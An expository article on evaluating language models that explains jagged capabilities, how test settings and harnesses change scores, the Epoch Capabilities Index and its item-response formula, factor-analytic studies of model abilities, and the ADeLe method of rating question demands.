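# Measuring What Language Models Can Do: Capability Profiles, Reliability and the Limits of Single Scores

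## What does a single score say about a language model, and what does it hide?

A language model is a computer program that learns from very large amounts of text how to continue any text a user gives it. These programs now answer questions, write software and prove theorems, and many also accept images. Developers and outside testers compare them mostly by benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, called items, with a rule for scoring the answers. The simplest score is accuracy, the share of items a model gets right. An aggregate score combines results from many items or benchmarks into one number, and companies usually put it first when they release a model.

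GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 OpenAI model, scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave the same model 544 questions that need no expertise. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. GPT-6 Astra attempted each question six times, and about 100 of its 3,264 answers were wrong, or about 3%. This is not an error rate for everyday use, because the researchers picked questions on which earlier models had made mistakes. The people who tried a quarter of the questions also got about 9% wrong. Still, someone who saw only the model's near-perfect score on research mathematics would not expect it to have trouble with questions of this kind.

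This uneven pattern is called jaggedness. A jagged model succeeds at tasks that people find hard and fails at tasks that people find easy. The term comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues, 2023), an experiment that randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts for it. On a product-development assignment with 18 subtasks, the consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work of 40% higher quality. A second assignment, which the researchers designed to be beyond GPT-4's abilities, required consultants to combine a spreadsheet with interviews. On that assignment, 84.5% of the consultants without AI reached the correct answer, against 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups with GPT-4.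 The experiment is good evidence that professionals working with GPT-4 in 2023 could misjudge which tasks it could do, but the model is now several generations old, so the results don't show which tasks current models can do.

In July 2024 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, posted the phrase "jagged intelligence" on social media. His example was a leading model that could not tell whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, reproduces the exchange that followed, in which Ethan Mollick replied within minutes with a link to the 2023 paper and Karpathy acknowledged that he might have come across it before. Metz (2026), in *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate*, credits Karpathy with the coinage and quotes his remark that "it's not always obvious which is which". The computer scientist Melanie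 Mitchell, in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, describes the most important consequence for testing: one skill often predicts similar skills in people, but not in these models. An exam that samples a few skills is therefore a less reliable guide to a model's other skills than to a person's.

### From single tests to merged indices

Older machine-learning systems mostly did one job, so testers could choose a measure to fit it. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, give the example of a program that detects a rare disease. Accuracy is a poor measure for such a program. If one patient in a hundred has the disease, a program that always answers "healthy" is 99% accurate but misses every case. Testers therefore count missed cases and false alarms separately.

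A general-purpose model has no single job to be tested on, so researchers turned to averaging scores across many tasks. In 2018, the GLUE benchmark averaged results over nine language tasks. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, followed in 2020, and its average was the standard headline figure for several years. Leading models then passed 90% on it. Phan, Gatti, Han and colleagues (2026), in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, thought this limited further measurement and built a harder test, Humanity's Last Exam. They were concerned about saturation, which occurs when the best models score so high on a benchmark that it no longer separates them. Once every leading model is within a few points of the top, chance and faulty answer keys can decide their ranking.

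Contamination is a different problem. It occurs when test items, or close copies, appear in a model's training data, so the model can reproduce answers it could not have worked out. The usual defence is to keep test items private. Kelly and colleagues, for example, published only 112 of their 544 questions.

The latest single scores combine benchmarks instead of averaging the items of one. The *Epoch Capabilities Index*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, puts results from many benchmarks on one scale so that models from different years can be compared. Such an index can remain useful after its older benchmarks saturate, because its makers can add harder ones.

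### A score belongs to a model together with its settings

"GPT-6 Astra's score" depends on how the model was tested as well as on the model itself. The tester chooses the reasoning effort (how much working the model writes out before it answers), whether the model may use tools such as web search or a calculator, how to word the prompt, and how many attempts to allow. Each of these choices can change the score.

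Kelly and colleagues ran many models at more than one level of effort, always without tools. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 got 79.3% of single attempts right at low effort and 91.7% at maximum effort. How attempts are counted matters just as much. On one set of questions, Google's small model Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite can correctly be said to score 68.7% on single attempts, 83.6% if one success in four attempts is enough, or 52.6% if all four must succeed.

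The software around a model can matter even more. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments, in which a model has to explore, work out how things behave, choose a goal and plan how to reach it. The benchmark's makers use a standard harness, the program that passes the task to the model and carries out its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* says this harness lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with it. The software vendor MindStudio reports in *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks* that the model scored 99.9% with another harness, which preserved its reasoning from one step to the next. MindStudio does not consider the second harness unfair in itself, since products such as ChatGPT may well work the same way in ordinary use. It objects to OpenAI's launch chart, which set the 99.9% beside the scores of older models that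 had run under less favourable conditions. This objection seems right. Either figure can be a fair description of GPT-6 Astra, but only runs under similar conditions can show how much it has improved on its predecessors.

Some testers now include the settings in the name of each entry they rank. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, lists "Claude Fable 5.1 (max with fallback) in Claude Code", which specifies the model, its effort level and the program that ran it.

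### Two models with the same average

Even with identical settings, an average can hide a difference that determines whether a model is usable. Suppose an insurer wants a model to handle claims, and each claim requires four skills: looking up the policy, calculating the payment, writing a letter to the customer and reading a scanned form. Model A succeeds 80% of the time at each skill. Model B also averages 80%, but it succeeds 100% of the time at the first three skills and 20% of the time at reading the form.

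A claim is handled correctly only if all four steps are correct, so Model B completes 20% of claims. Model A's share depends on how often its failures fall on the same claims. If the failures are independent, it completes 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. If they always coincide, it completes 80%, and if they never coincide, it completes 20%. Model A is therefore never worse than Model B at completing claims and is probably much better, though the insurer could not safely use either without supervision.

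Suppose now that a clerk reads the forms. Model B completes every claim, while Model A, with three steps left and independent failures, still gets only about 51% right. Model B is now the better choice, but an insurer could not have predicted this from the average of 80%. It would need the four separate figures to see that hiring the clerk was worthwhile.

The average itself depends on how much weight each skill receives. Let the fourth skill count for more or less, and divide the remaining weight equally among the other three:

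| Weight of reading the form | Weight of each other skill | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 80 | 92 |
| 25% | 25% | 80 | 80 |
| 40% | 20% | 80 | 68 |

Model A scores 80 whatever the weights, because it is equally good at everything. Model B's score is 100 minus 80 times the weight on its weak skill, so it leads when that weight is below one quarter and trails when it is above. Changing the weights can therefore reverse the ranking even though both models' skill scores in the table stay the same.

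Real rankings reverse in the same way. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on Epoch AI's index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164. On a version of the index built only from software-engineering benchmarks, GPT-6 Astra scores 164 and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that most generations of Anthropic's models do better on software than their general scores suggest.

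The weights behind a single score reflect someone's view of what matters. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, describe a benchmark of 206 tasks in eleven fields, including chip design, law and biology. They deliberately left out government and real estate because they think a benchmark for the strongest models should cover the fields those models will affect most, and that selecting fields by their share of the economy is a mistake. A government office choosing a model could reasonably want government work included. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first overall on their benchmark, but they call it bad at software engineering.

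A single score can also hide a gap within one narrow skill. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, trained a small language model on a million solutions of the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a grid until they are in order. The model failed on only two of 3,000 randomly scrambled boards, an accuracy of 99.9%. Bhatia then gave it a board one move from completion. It made a few moves and lost by trying to slide a tile that could not move, having assigned its first wrong steps a probability of over 97%. Only about one random board in three million lies within 20 moves of the solution, so the training data included almost none. A random test is also likely to miss them, since the chance that 3,000 boards include even one is about one in a thousand. The 99.9% score is accurate for random boards but doesn't predict performance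 on these easy ones. Bhatia's model is tiny and was trained only on this puzzle, so it illustrates how an average can miss a gap without proving that large models fail for the same reason.

### Breadth, level and reliability

A single score combines a model's breadth, level and reliability, which a user would want to know separately. Breadth is the range of abilities the model has. Level is how hard a task it can manage within an ability. Reliability is how consistently it gives correct output when a task is repeated, either exactly or with slight changes.

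Suppose three hypothetical models take a test with ten subjects and ten questions in each, ranging from easy to hard. The first answers every question correctly in six subjects and none in the other four. The second answers the six easiest questions in every subject. The third has a 60% chance of answering any question correctly, regardless of subject or difficulty. The first two score 60%, and the third should score about the same. If the test is repeated, the first two get the same 60 questions right again, while the third gets a different set right. A user could rely on the first model in its six subjects and the second for easier questions, but would have to check every answer from the third. Real models combine all three kinds of weakness, and a single score does not show how much of each they have.

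Breadth is particularly easy to overlook, because a benchmark contains only what its makers thought to include, and one question may draw on several abilities. Jo and Wilson point out that a single question in MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, can require factual recall, command of language and more than one form of reasoning, so a higher score does not show which of these improved. Exams rarely test other skills, such as working out what a user wants, because exam questions spell out the task. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, judges that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty understanding what the user wanted, though this is one commentator's assessment and not a measurement.

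### Performance and ability

A model's performance is the share of a given set of test items that it gets right. Ability is a property of the model itself, which testers can only estimate. If the items become harder, performance falls even though the model has not changed.

Inferring ability from performance requires assumptions, and Jo and Wilson argue that most testers never state theirs. Plain averaging treats every item as equally informative and every error as random noise. That is tolerable for a student who has an off day, but a model's errors often shift systematically with the phrasing of a question, the settings and the surrounding conversation. Since a benchmark usually contains only one phrasing of each question, these shifts may not cancel out over the test.

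Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, instead estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of items together. Items that better separate strong from weak test-takers carry more weight, so two language models with the same accuracy can receive different ability estimates if they got different items wrong. Jo and Wilson want testers to declare which approach they have used, because "capability" means something different in each. They do not claim that any one approach is correct.

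### What one number is good for

Single scores are still useful for quick comparisons when the items and settings are the same, and some of those comparisons are very secure. GPT-6.2 Astra was ahead of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite in all four groups of questions that Kelly and colleagues used, from arithmetic to vision. If one model leads in every part of a test, it stays ahead however the parts are weighted. The choice of weights matters when the leaders are close and have different strengths, which is common at the top of current rankings.

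A single score can also track a trend. On those same questions, at maximum effort, Claude Opus 5 got 81.3% of single attempts right and its successor, Claude Opus 5.5, got 91.2%. This is clearly an improvement, but its size is harder to interpret. The gain of about ten points removed more than half of the errors, whereas a ten-point gain from a starting score of 50% would have removed a fifth.

A high rank also doesn't show that a model meets a given standard. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work. None of the models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard Epoch AI sets for an employee.

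## How much of a model's performance can one number capture?

A language model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on most others. A new model that beats its predecessor at competition mathematics will probably also beat it at repairing software and answering biology questions, although these tasks appear to have little in common. Benchmarks don't all rank models in the same order, so one number per model loses some of the information in the separate scores. But the rankings are similar enough that it is worth testing how much one number can capture.

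The case rests on item response theory. Students often sit different exams, and a student who gets 70% on a hard exam may be better than one who gets 85% on an easy exam. The theory makes their scores comparable by putting ability and difficulty on one scale. A student whose ability equals a question's difficulty has an even chance of answering it correctly. That chance follows an S-shaped curve, rising for easier questions and falling for harder ones. A statistician can compare two exams using the students who sat both. If those students did much worse on one exam, it was harder, and the statistician can adjust everyone else's marks for that.

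### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index treats language models as the students and whole benchmarks as the questions. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method, and Epoch AI updates the index as new results arrive. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, which is the index value. D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is its slope. When C equals D, the exponential term is 1 and the expected score is 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point.

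Epoch AI illustrates the slope with two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract grid puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A model with a capability of 140 is 5.4 points below both. Its expected score on WeirdML is 1 / (1 + exp(0.08 × 5.4)), or 39%. Its expected score on ARC-AGI is 1 / (1 + exp(0.21 × 5.4)), or about 25%.

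| Model's capability | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to rise from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI therefore separates models sharply when their capability is near 145 and hardly at all when they are far above or below it. WeirdML separates them less sharply but over a much wider range.

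A computer estimates C, D and a together by searching for the values that best reproduce all the observed scores. Epoch AI reports each model's capability with a 90% interval. A model enters the index only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, because scores near the ends of a curve provide little information about the model's capability.

The formula uses only the difference between C and D, so adding ten points to every model and every benchmark would leave all the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. A score of 160 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with other models' scores. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, when the index launched, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the "time horizon" measured by METR, an independent evaluation group. A model's time horizon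 is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long those tasks take people.

Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026, The Epoch Brief, put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at a record 174, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 169. Six days later, Epoch AI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Claude Fable 5.2. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released a year earlier, is at 154 in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. The slopes above predict WeirdML scores of 87% for a model at 169 and 91% for a model at 174. For ARC-AGI they predict 99.3% and 99.8%, a difference too small to measure in practice. OpenAI reports 98.5% for GPT-6 Astra on the original ARC-AGI, close to the predicted 99.3%.

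### What the index predicts

A single number can be consistent with uneven scores across benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* lists GPT-5 mini, at medium effort, with a capability of 142. The model scored 78% on a mock version of a competition for strong high-school mathematicians and 19% on FrontierMath. The same capability C can produce both scores because FrontierMath has a much higher difficulty D. A model that did much better or worse on a benchmark than other models of the same capability would be evidence against using a single number.

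Ho and colleagues looked for such departures in 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They measured the fit with R², the share of the variation in scores that the predictions account for. R² averaged 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. These are good results for such a simple formula, though it was fitted to the same scores it was predicting. The results show that one number can summarise known scores fairly well, which is easier than forecasting new ones.

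A harder test is to predict something outside the index. Ho and colleagues took the models for which METR had measured a time horizon, used about 60% of them to relate capability to the logarithm of the time horizon, and checked the relation on the rest, where the R² was 0.85. Using scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, in place of capability gave 0.75, and the median for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. A few single benchmarks did better than the index, including FrontierMath with 0.97, but on far fewer models. This test is probably the best evidence for the index, but the evidence is weaker than 0.85 suggests, because newer models have both higher capability and longer time horizons, and any two quantities that rise over time will correlate.

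The formula's largest errors followed a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, and worse on GeoBench, which asks where a photograph was taken. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

### A component called "Claudiness"

The index assumes that there is one dimension and treats all other variation in scores as error. Principal component analysis can show whether the data have more than one. It takes a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model, called the first component. If models that score high in mathematics also tend to score high in software and biology, a sum that includes all three will vary a great deal, because the differences between models add up. The second component is the weighted sum that captures the most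 remaining variation while being uncorrelated with the first, and further components are defined in the same way. If the benchmarks measured unrelated abilities, no component would account for much more of the variation than the others.

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham ran this analysis on the index's data. The first component captured about half the variance. The weights Burnham lists are all positive and similar, from 0.19 to 0.30, so the component behaves much like a plain average of the benchmarks.

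Burnham compared the other components with those of random data in a table of the same size. Only the second component was larger than chance would produce, and only barely. It gave positive weight to benchmarks on which models operate a computer or do simulated office work, and negative weight to video questions, a test of visual physics and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Burnham was trying to describe this combination when a colleague remarked, "it's Claude". The five models with the highest values on this component were all Claude models, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI.

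The general component leaves half the variance unexplained, though much of the remainder looks like noise. The true share it explains could be somewhat lower. Most models have no scores on most benchmarks, and Burnham filled each gap using the five most similar models, which probably makes the table look more regular than it is. On the other hand, Burnham used only benchmarks created since 2023. Including much older and weaker models would probably have made the general component larger, because those models do worse at nearly everything.

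Burnham offers two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well models do at tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise that ability, which improves the model at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers have to work on each one separately. The scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers fund work on all the abilities at once.

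Benchmark scores would look nearly the same under the contingent and deep explanations, so we can't tell which is right from the size of the first component. The history of AI has examples that fit each. DeepMind's AlphaGo played Go better than any person and could do nothing else, which fits the contingent explanation. Early language models, trained only to predict the next word of ordinary text, overtook many programs built for particular language tasks, which fits the deep explanation better.

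Burnham counts the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on software agents and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. The large sums developers spend on training material for particular industries might be stronger evidence, but only if that training doesn't help with other tasks, which outsiders usually can't check.

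Burnham proposes finding a benchmark that measures something unusual and has not leaked into training data, then checking whether scores on it follow the general component. They should in a deep world but not in a contingent one, where no developer would have worked on that ability. But outsiders do not know what developers trained their models on, so they do not know what counts as unusual. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract the most attention, so a collection of well-known unusual tests would make the models look less general than they are.

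The answer matters for forecasts because general progress in a contingent world continues only as long as developers can fund each improvement separately, whereas some improvements in a deep world occur without separate funding.

### One factor, three factors or eight

Earlier researchers used factor analysis, a close relative of principal component analysis, to study the same question and reached conflicting answers. Factor analysis separates the variation that several tests share from the variation specific to each test, and explains the shared part with a few hidden factors.

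Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models on 27 tasks. Scores on different tasks had an average correlation of 0.56, and three factors explained 82% of the variance. The researchers labelled these factors comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word). Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at language modelling, a trade-off that a single number would hide. The sample was small for this kind of analysis, and the factor model fit poorly by standard measures. A second analysis, using methods better suited to small samples, found three similar factors.

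*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, by Ilić and Gignac, found something closer to a single dimension. Ilić's first version, from 2023, reported one general factor. The later version with Gignac used scores collected in March 2024 from Hugging Face, a public repository of models. After removing near-duplicates, they compared 591 models on 12 tests. They again found a general factor, along with a narrower one that combined specialised knowledge with reading and writing. They point out that people's scores on different mental tests also correlate, with a general factor accounting for 40 to 50% of the variance, close to Burnham's figure for models. They leave open whether the factor in models reflects intelligence or only what the models have learned. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) also concluded that Hugging Face's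 public ranking mostly orders models by a single characteristic.

In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) derived eight factors from 60 models and 44 tasks, including long-document comprehension, exactness and graduate-level reasoning. Two of the models had almost the same rating (1322 and 1316) on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, but their strengths on the eight factors differed markedly. Tasks that looked alike sometimes depended on different factors. GPQA and TriviaQA are both question-answering tasks, but GPQA fell under graduate-level reasoning and TriviaQA under long-document comprehension.

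These counts are less contradictory than they seem. The three factors Burnell and colleagues found correlated with one another at between 0.22 and 0.51, and correlated factors can fall under a general one. Psychologists describe human abilities this way, placing broad abilities such as reasoning and reading under a general factor. The number of factors also depends on when an analyst stops adding them. Maimon and colleagues stopped once they had covered 85% of the variance, and they describe eight as a compromise for their set of tasks, not the uniquely correct number.

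The choice of models and tests matters at least as much. A factor analysis can detect an ability only if the models in the sample differ in it. Suppose five models score 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% in mathematics, and all score 30% at counting objects in pictures. The analysis detects only mathematics, because the counting scores do not vary. If a sixth model that scores 90% at counting is added, a second dimension appears, even though the first five models have not changed. The analysis of the first five would also have missed counting if they had all scored 95% at it.

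This also explains how one number can fit so well even though models' abilities are so uneven. A weakness that all models share does not affect the index, because the fit treats it as a property of the benchmark. If every model is bad at counting, the formula gives the counting benchmark a high difficulty and still predicts scores accurately. The index therefore describes how models differ from one another well, but contains no information about how they differ from people.

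### Adding people to the scale

In September 2026 a group of researchers published a version of the index that added several groups of people as test-takers, from average adults to committees of experts, using scores from earlier studies. These groups did not fit on a single scale with the models. In the index's formula, a test-taker with a higher C has a higher expected score on every benchmark, whatever the benchmark's difficulty or slope. But people with science and engineering degrees score 98% on ARC-AGI, and highly educated people working outside their own field score 22% on GPQA Diamond, where guessing among four answers would give 25%. Many models do well on GPQA Diamond and badly on ARC-AGI. No value of C can put people above such a model on ARC-AGI and below it on GPQA Diamond.

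The researchers therefore gave each test-taker four abilities. Each benchmark has a weight for each ability, and the expected score depends on whether the weighted sum exceeds the benchmark's difficulty. For multiple-choice tests, the lowest expected score is what guessing would give. Because the abilities are added, strength in one can make up for weakness in another. This is often unrealistic, since failing one step can mean failing the whole task. The researchers also tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its abilities at once, but the computation never converged.

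They named the four axes after the benchmarks that depend most purely on each:

| Axis | Benchmarks that define it | The best models compared with people, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, a test of visual physics | Probably above average people, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Chemistry and biology exams, GPQA, FrontierMath | Above every human group |
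| Agentic capabilities | Long software and freelance tasks | About level with skilled generalists |
| Legacy question answering | Older, mostly saturated tests | Unknown, since no leading model has taken the tests that best define it |

Four axes predicted scores left out of the fit far better than one axis did. The sum of the log probabilities assigned to the true scores, the usual measure for such comparisons, improved by about 1,000, with a standard error of 33. This is strong evidence against one scale for people and models together, but much weaker evidence against one scale for models alone, because the comparison included the human scores and the benchmarks that people find easy, which no single scale could fit.

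The four axes are estimated from little data. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark have a score, about six scores for each test-taker. With so few scores, very different sets of abilities explain the data equally well, and repeated runs of the computation at first produced two different sets of axes. The researchers therefore had to assume that experts are at least as good as skilled generalists on every axis, and committees at least as good as their members. They also assumed, less strictly, that each new model in a family improves on the last. All ten runs agreed on the axes only when both assumptions were included.

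Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups elsewhere. In those runs, the best models were still below average people in fluid intelligence but close to overtaking every human group on agentic tasks. Both placements fit the scores equally well, so the models' positions relative to one another are much more certain than their positions relative to people.

The finding that human experts still led in fluid intelligence needs particular caution because the researchers finished in the last days of August 2026, too early to take much account of GPT-6 Astra. They expected models to match experts on this axis in spring 2027 and top performers in mid-2028. OpenAI has since reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2 and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, where its predecessor had scored 17.8%. The model reached 99.9% only with the more favourable harness. Still, in OpenAI's announcement, Greg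 Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation says the model beat the foundation's human baseline for efficiency on 96% of levels and in effect reached human performance on this benchmark.

The experts' lead before GPT-6 Astra was also less certain than it looked. The analysis includes no expert scores on any of the three benchmarks that define the axis. Experts rank high on that axis largely because the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists. On the original ARC-AGI, generalists score 98%, and OpenAI's table shows several models from before GPT-6 Astra at 97.5% or 98.5%. On ARC-AGI-2, average people score 60% and a human panel scored 99.9%, so only the panel is still ahead of GPT-6 Astra.

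The finding therefore no longer holds for abstract puzzles. The third benchmark on the axis tests predictions about simple physical scenes. Three volunteers were nearly perfect on it, but OpenAI's announcement gives no result for it. People may well keep an advantage on visual tasks, since the strongest models still make mistakes on simple questions about pictures in Humanity's First Exam. If so, "fluid intelligence" combines two abilities, and models are now better at one than the other. A single score for it would then have the same fault as a single score for everything.

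### A scale that depends on its population

Every method in this section derives its scale from a particular set of models and benchmarks. The ADeLe Team considers this a basic flaw. Its own method rates what each task demands, so it doesn't need a population of models. The team argues that factor analysis works for people because human abilities have a stable structure and psychologists spent decades assembling a diverse set of tests. Models change every few months, and the available benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning. The team makes the same objection to Epoch AI's index, where a model's value depends on which other models and benchmarks are used to fit it.

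Epoch AI accepts that a model's index value may shift slightly when new results arrive, even if the model's own scores have not changed. GPT-6 Astra's value was 166 in Lee's comparison of its mathematics and software scores and 169 in the November newsletter. The change could come from new scores for the model, a new fit of the whole index, or both. It is larger than the two-point gap between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 in the earlier comparison, so a narrow lead on the index means little.

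The choice of benchmarks has a more direct effect. True item response theory works with individual questions, while the index uses each benchmark's average, because question-level results are often unavailable. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would therefore double its weight, even if every model's answers stayed the same.

Epoch AI replies that the index is for comparing models and following trends, and that its values mean nothing in isolation. This answers part of the objection, because if a new fit raises all recent models by three points, their order stays the same and the trend changes little. Some changes in the index are also confirmed by other measures. Epoch AI reports that the best score grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, with the acceleration starting in April 2024. Growth in METR's time horizons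 also sped up that year, though by 40%, compared with 90% for the index.

But a trend can also mislead. When Ho and colleagues tested their method for detecting accelerations on simulated data that contained none, the method raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average. Developers can also train their models specifically to score highly on well-known benchmarks, and Epoch AI concedes that the index overestimates those models. If the practice became more common, the index would rise faster than the abilities it is meant to track.

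Anthropic relied on a trend of this kind in April 2026, when it assessed whether AI was accelerating its own research.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model and its testing, uses a private version of the index with about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic compared the slope of the trend before and after a chosen date and found that progress was 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast afterward, depending on the date. It attributed the increase to human research rather than help from AI, based on staff interviews and other evidence that the index could not provide.

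The ADeLe Team cites this system card as support for its objection, and the card does support the part about benchmarks. Anthropic names the selection of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty and says that a different reasonable selection could make the model look stronger or weaker. Most of its benchmarks were also too easy for Claude Mythos Preview, which made the model's own value imprecise. The card gives less support to the part about the changing population of models. Anthropic removed groups of models and families of benchmarks in turn and found the ratio of slopes relatively stable, although it concluded that the size of the increase varied significantly with the data and the method. The evidence that progress had sped up was therefore stronger than the evidence for any estimate of how much.

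## How is a capability profile built?

A capability profile gives a separate estimate for each of a model's abilities. To build one, researchers need a list of abilities, a way to measure how much of each ability a question requires, and a rule for turning right and wrong answers into levels. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, describe a particularly detailed method called ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels". They list the abilities before they test any model and rate every question on each ability, so they can profile a model without needing other models' answers.

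### Eighteen scales

The first version of ADeLe has 18 scales:

| Group | Scales |
|---|---|
| General abilities (11) | Attention and scanning; verbal comprehension; verbal expression; abstraction and learning; identifying relevant information; critical thinking; knowing what one does and does not know; social cognition; logical reasoning; quantitative reasoning; spatial and physical reasoning |
| Knowledge (5) | Natural sciences; applied sciences; formal sciences; social sciences and humanities; everyday knowledge |
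| Extraneous demands (2) | Atypicality; volume |

The extraneous scales cover features that make a question harder without requiring more ability. Atypicality is how unusual a question is, which matters because common questions are more likely to be contaminated. Volume is the amount of work involved. Ten simple additions that must all be right are much harder than one, but require no more skill at arithmetic. The researchers also record how hard each answer is to guess, from 0 to 100, because answer options make a question easier.

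Zhou and colleagues started from an earlier list of 14 abilities that drew on human psychology, animal research and AI. They kept seven that apply to language models, dropped others such as auditory processing, and split some of the seven into narrower abilities. They treat two abilities as different if many conceivable tasks would need a lot of one and little of the other, even if the same models tend to be good at both. The list can therefore include abilities that factor analysis would miss because today's models do not differ on them. Their example is reasoning, on which models might not have differed much until they began routinely writing out their working.

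Each scale runs from 0, for a question that does not need the ability, to 5+. A rubric describes every level and gives three example questions for it. To make the levels comparable across scales, the researchers tied them to the share of people who would answer correctly. As a rule of thumb, one person in ten can answer a level-2 question, one in a hundred a level-3 question, and one in 10,000 a level-5 question. On the knowledge scales, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary, middle, high-school, undergraduate and graduate education.

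Formally, a question's level is the lowest *l* for which at least 95% of random groups of 10^*l* people would include someone who answers it correctly. The paper says "highest", but the definition only works with "lowest", because a larger group is always more likely to include such a person. Suppose one person in a hundred can answer a question. A group of 100 includes such a person about 63% of the time and a group of 1,000 almost always does, so the question is at level 3.

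Zhou and colleagues leave checking these proportions to future work, and one of their own examples suggests a check is needed. In the Sally–Anne test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the test-taker has to work out where Sally will look. The researchers suggest that this may be level 4 for social cognition. By their rule, only about one person in a thousand could then answer it, although most young schoolchildren can. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) translates the demand levels into success rates for the world's population.

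### A model rates the questions

The ADeLe battery, or set of questions, comes from 20 benchmarks that contain 63 tasks. Most of them appeared at AI conferences in 2024. The researchers took up to 500 questions from each task, for a total of 21,996. They removed about 16% after OpenAI's GPT-4o flagged the answer key as wrong or the question as subjective or ambiguous. Later they removed about another 12% because two models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not give clearly matching grades on whether an answer was correct. This left 16,108 questions.

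GPT-4o also rated the demands. For each scale, the researchers gave it the rubric and the question and told it to reason step by step before choosing a whole number from 0 to 5. With 18 scales, this produced 289,944 ratings. For example, GPT-4o gave one question about a 58-year-old man a 5 for applied sciences, a 4 for natural sciences, a 3 for logical reasoning and a 0 for social cognition.

Five of the paper's authors checked a sample of 50 questions for each scale, or 900 in all. Three rated each question separately. The group then discussed every question on which the ratings differed by two levels or more, and settled the others by majority vote. Their index of agreement is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when the ratings vary as much as random ones would. Agreement among the people's separate ratings averaged 0.83, and GPT-4o's agreement with their final ratings averaged 0.86. GPT-4o's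 lowest score was 0.75, on applied sciences, but researchers generally regard anything above 0.7 as good. Using raters who had not helped to write the rubrics would have been a stronger test.

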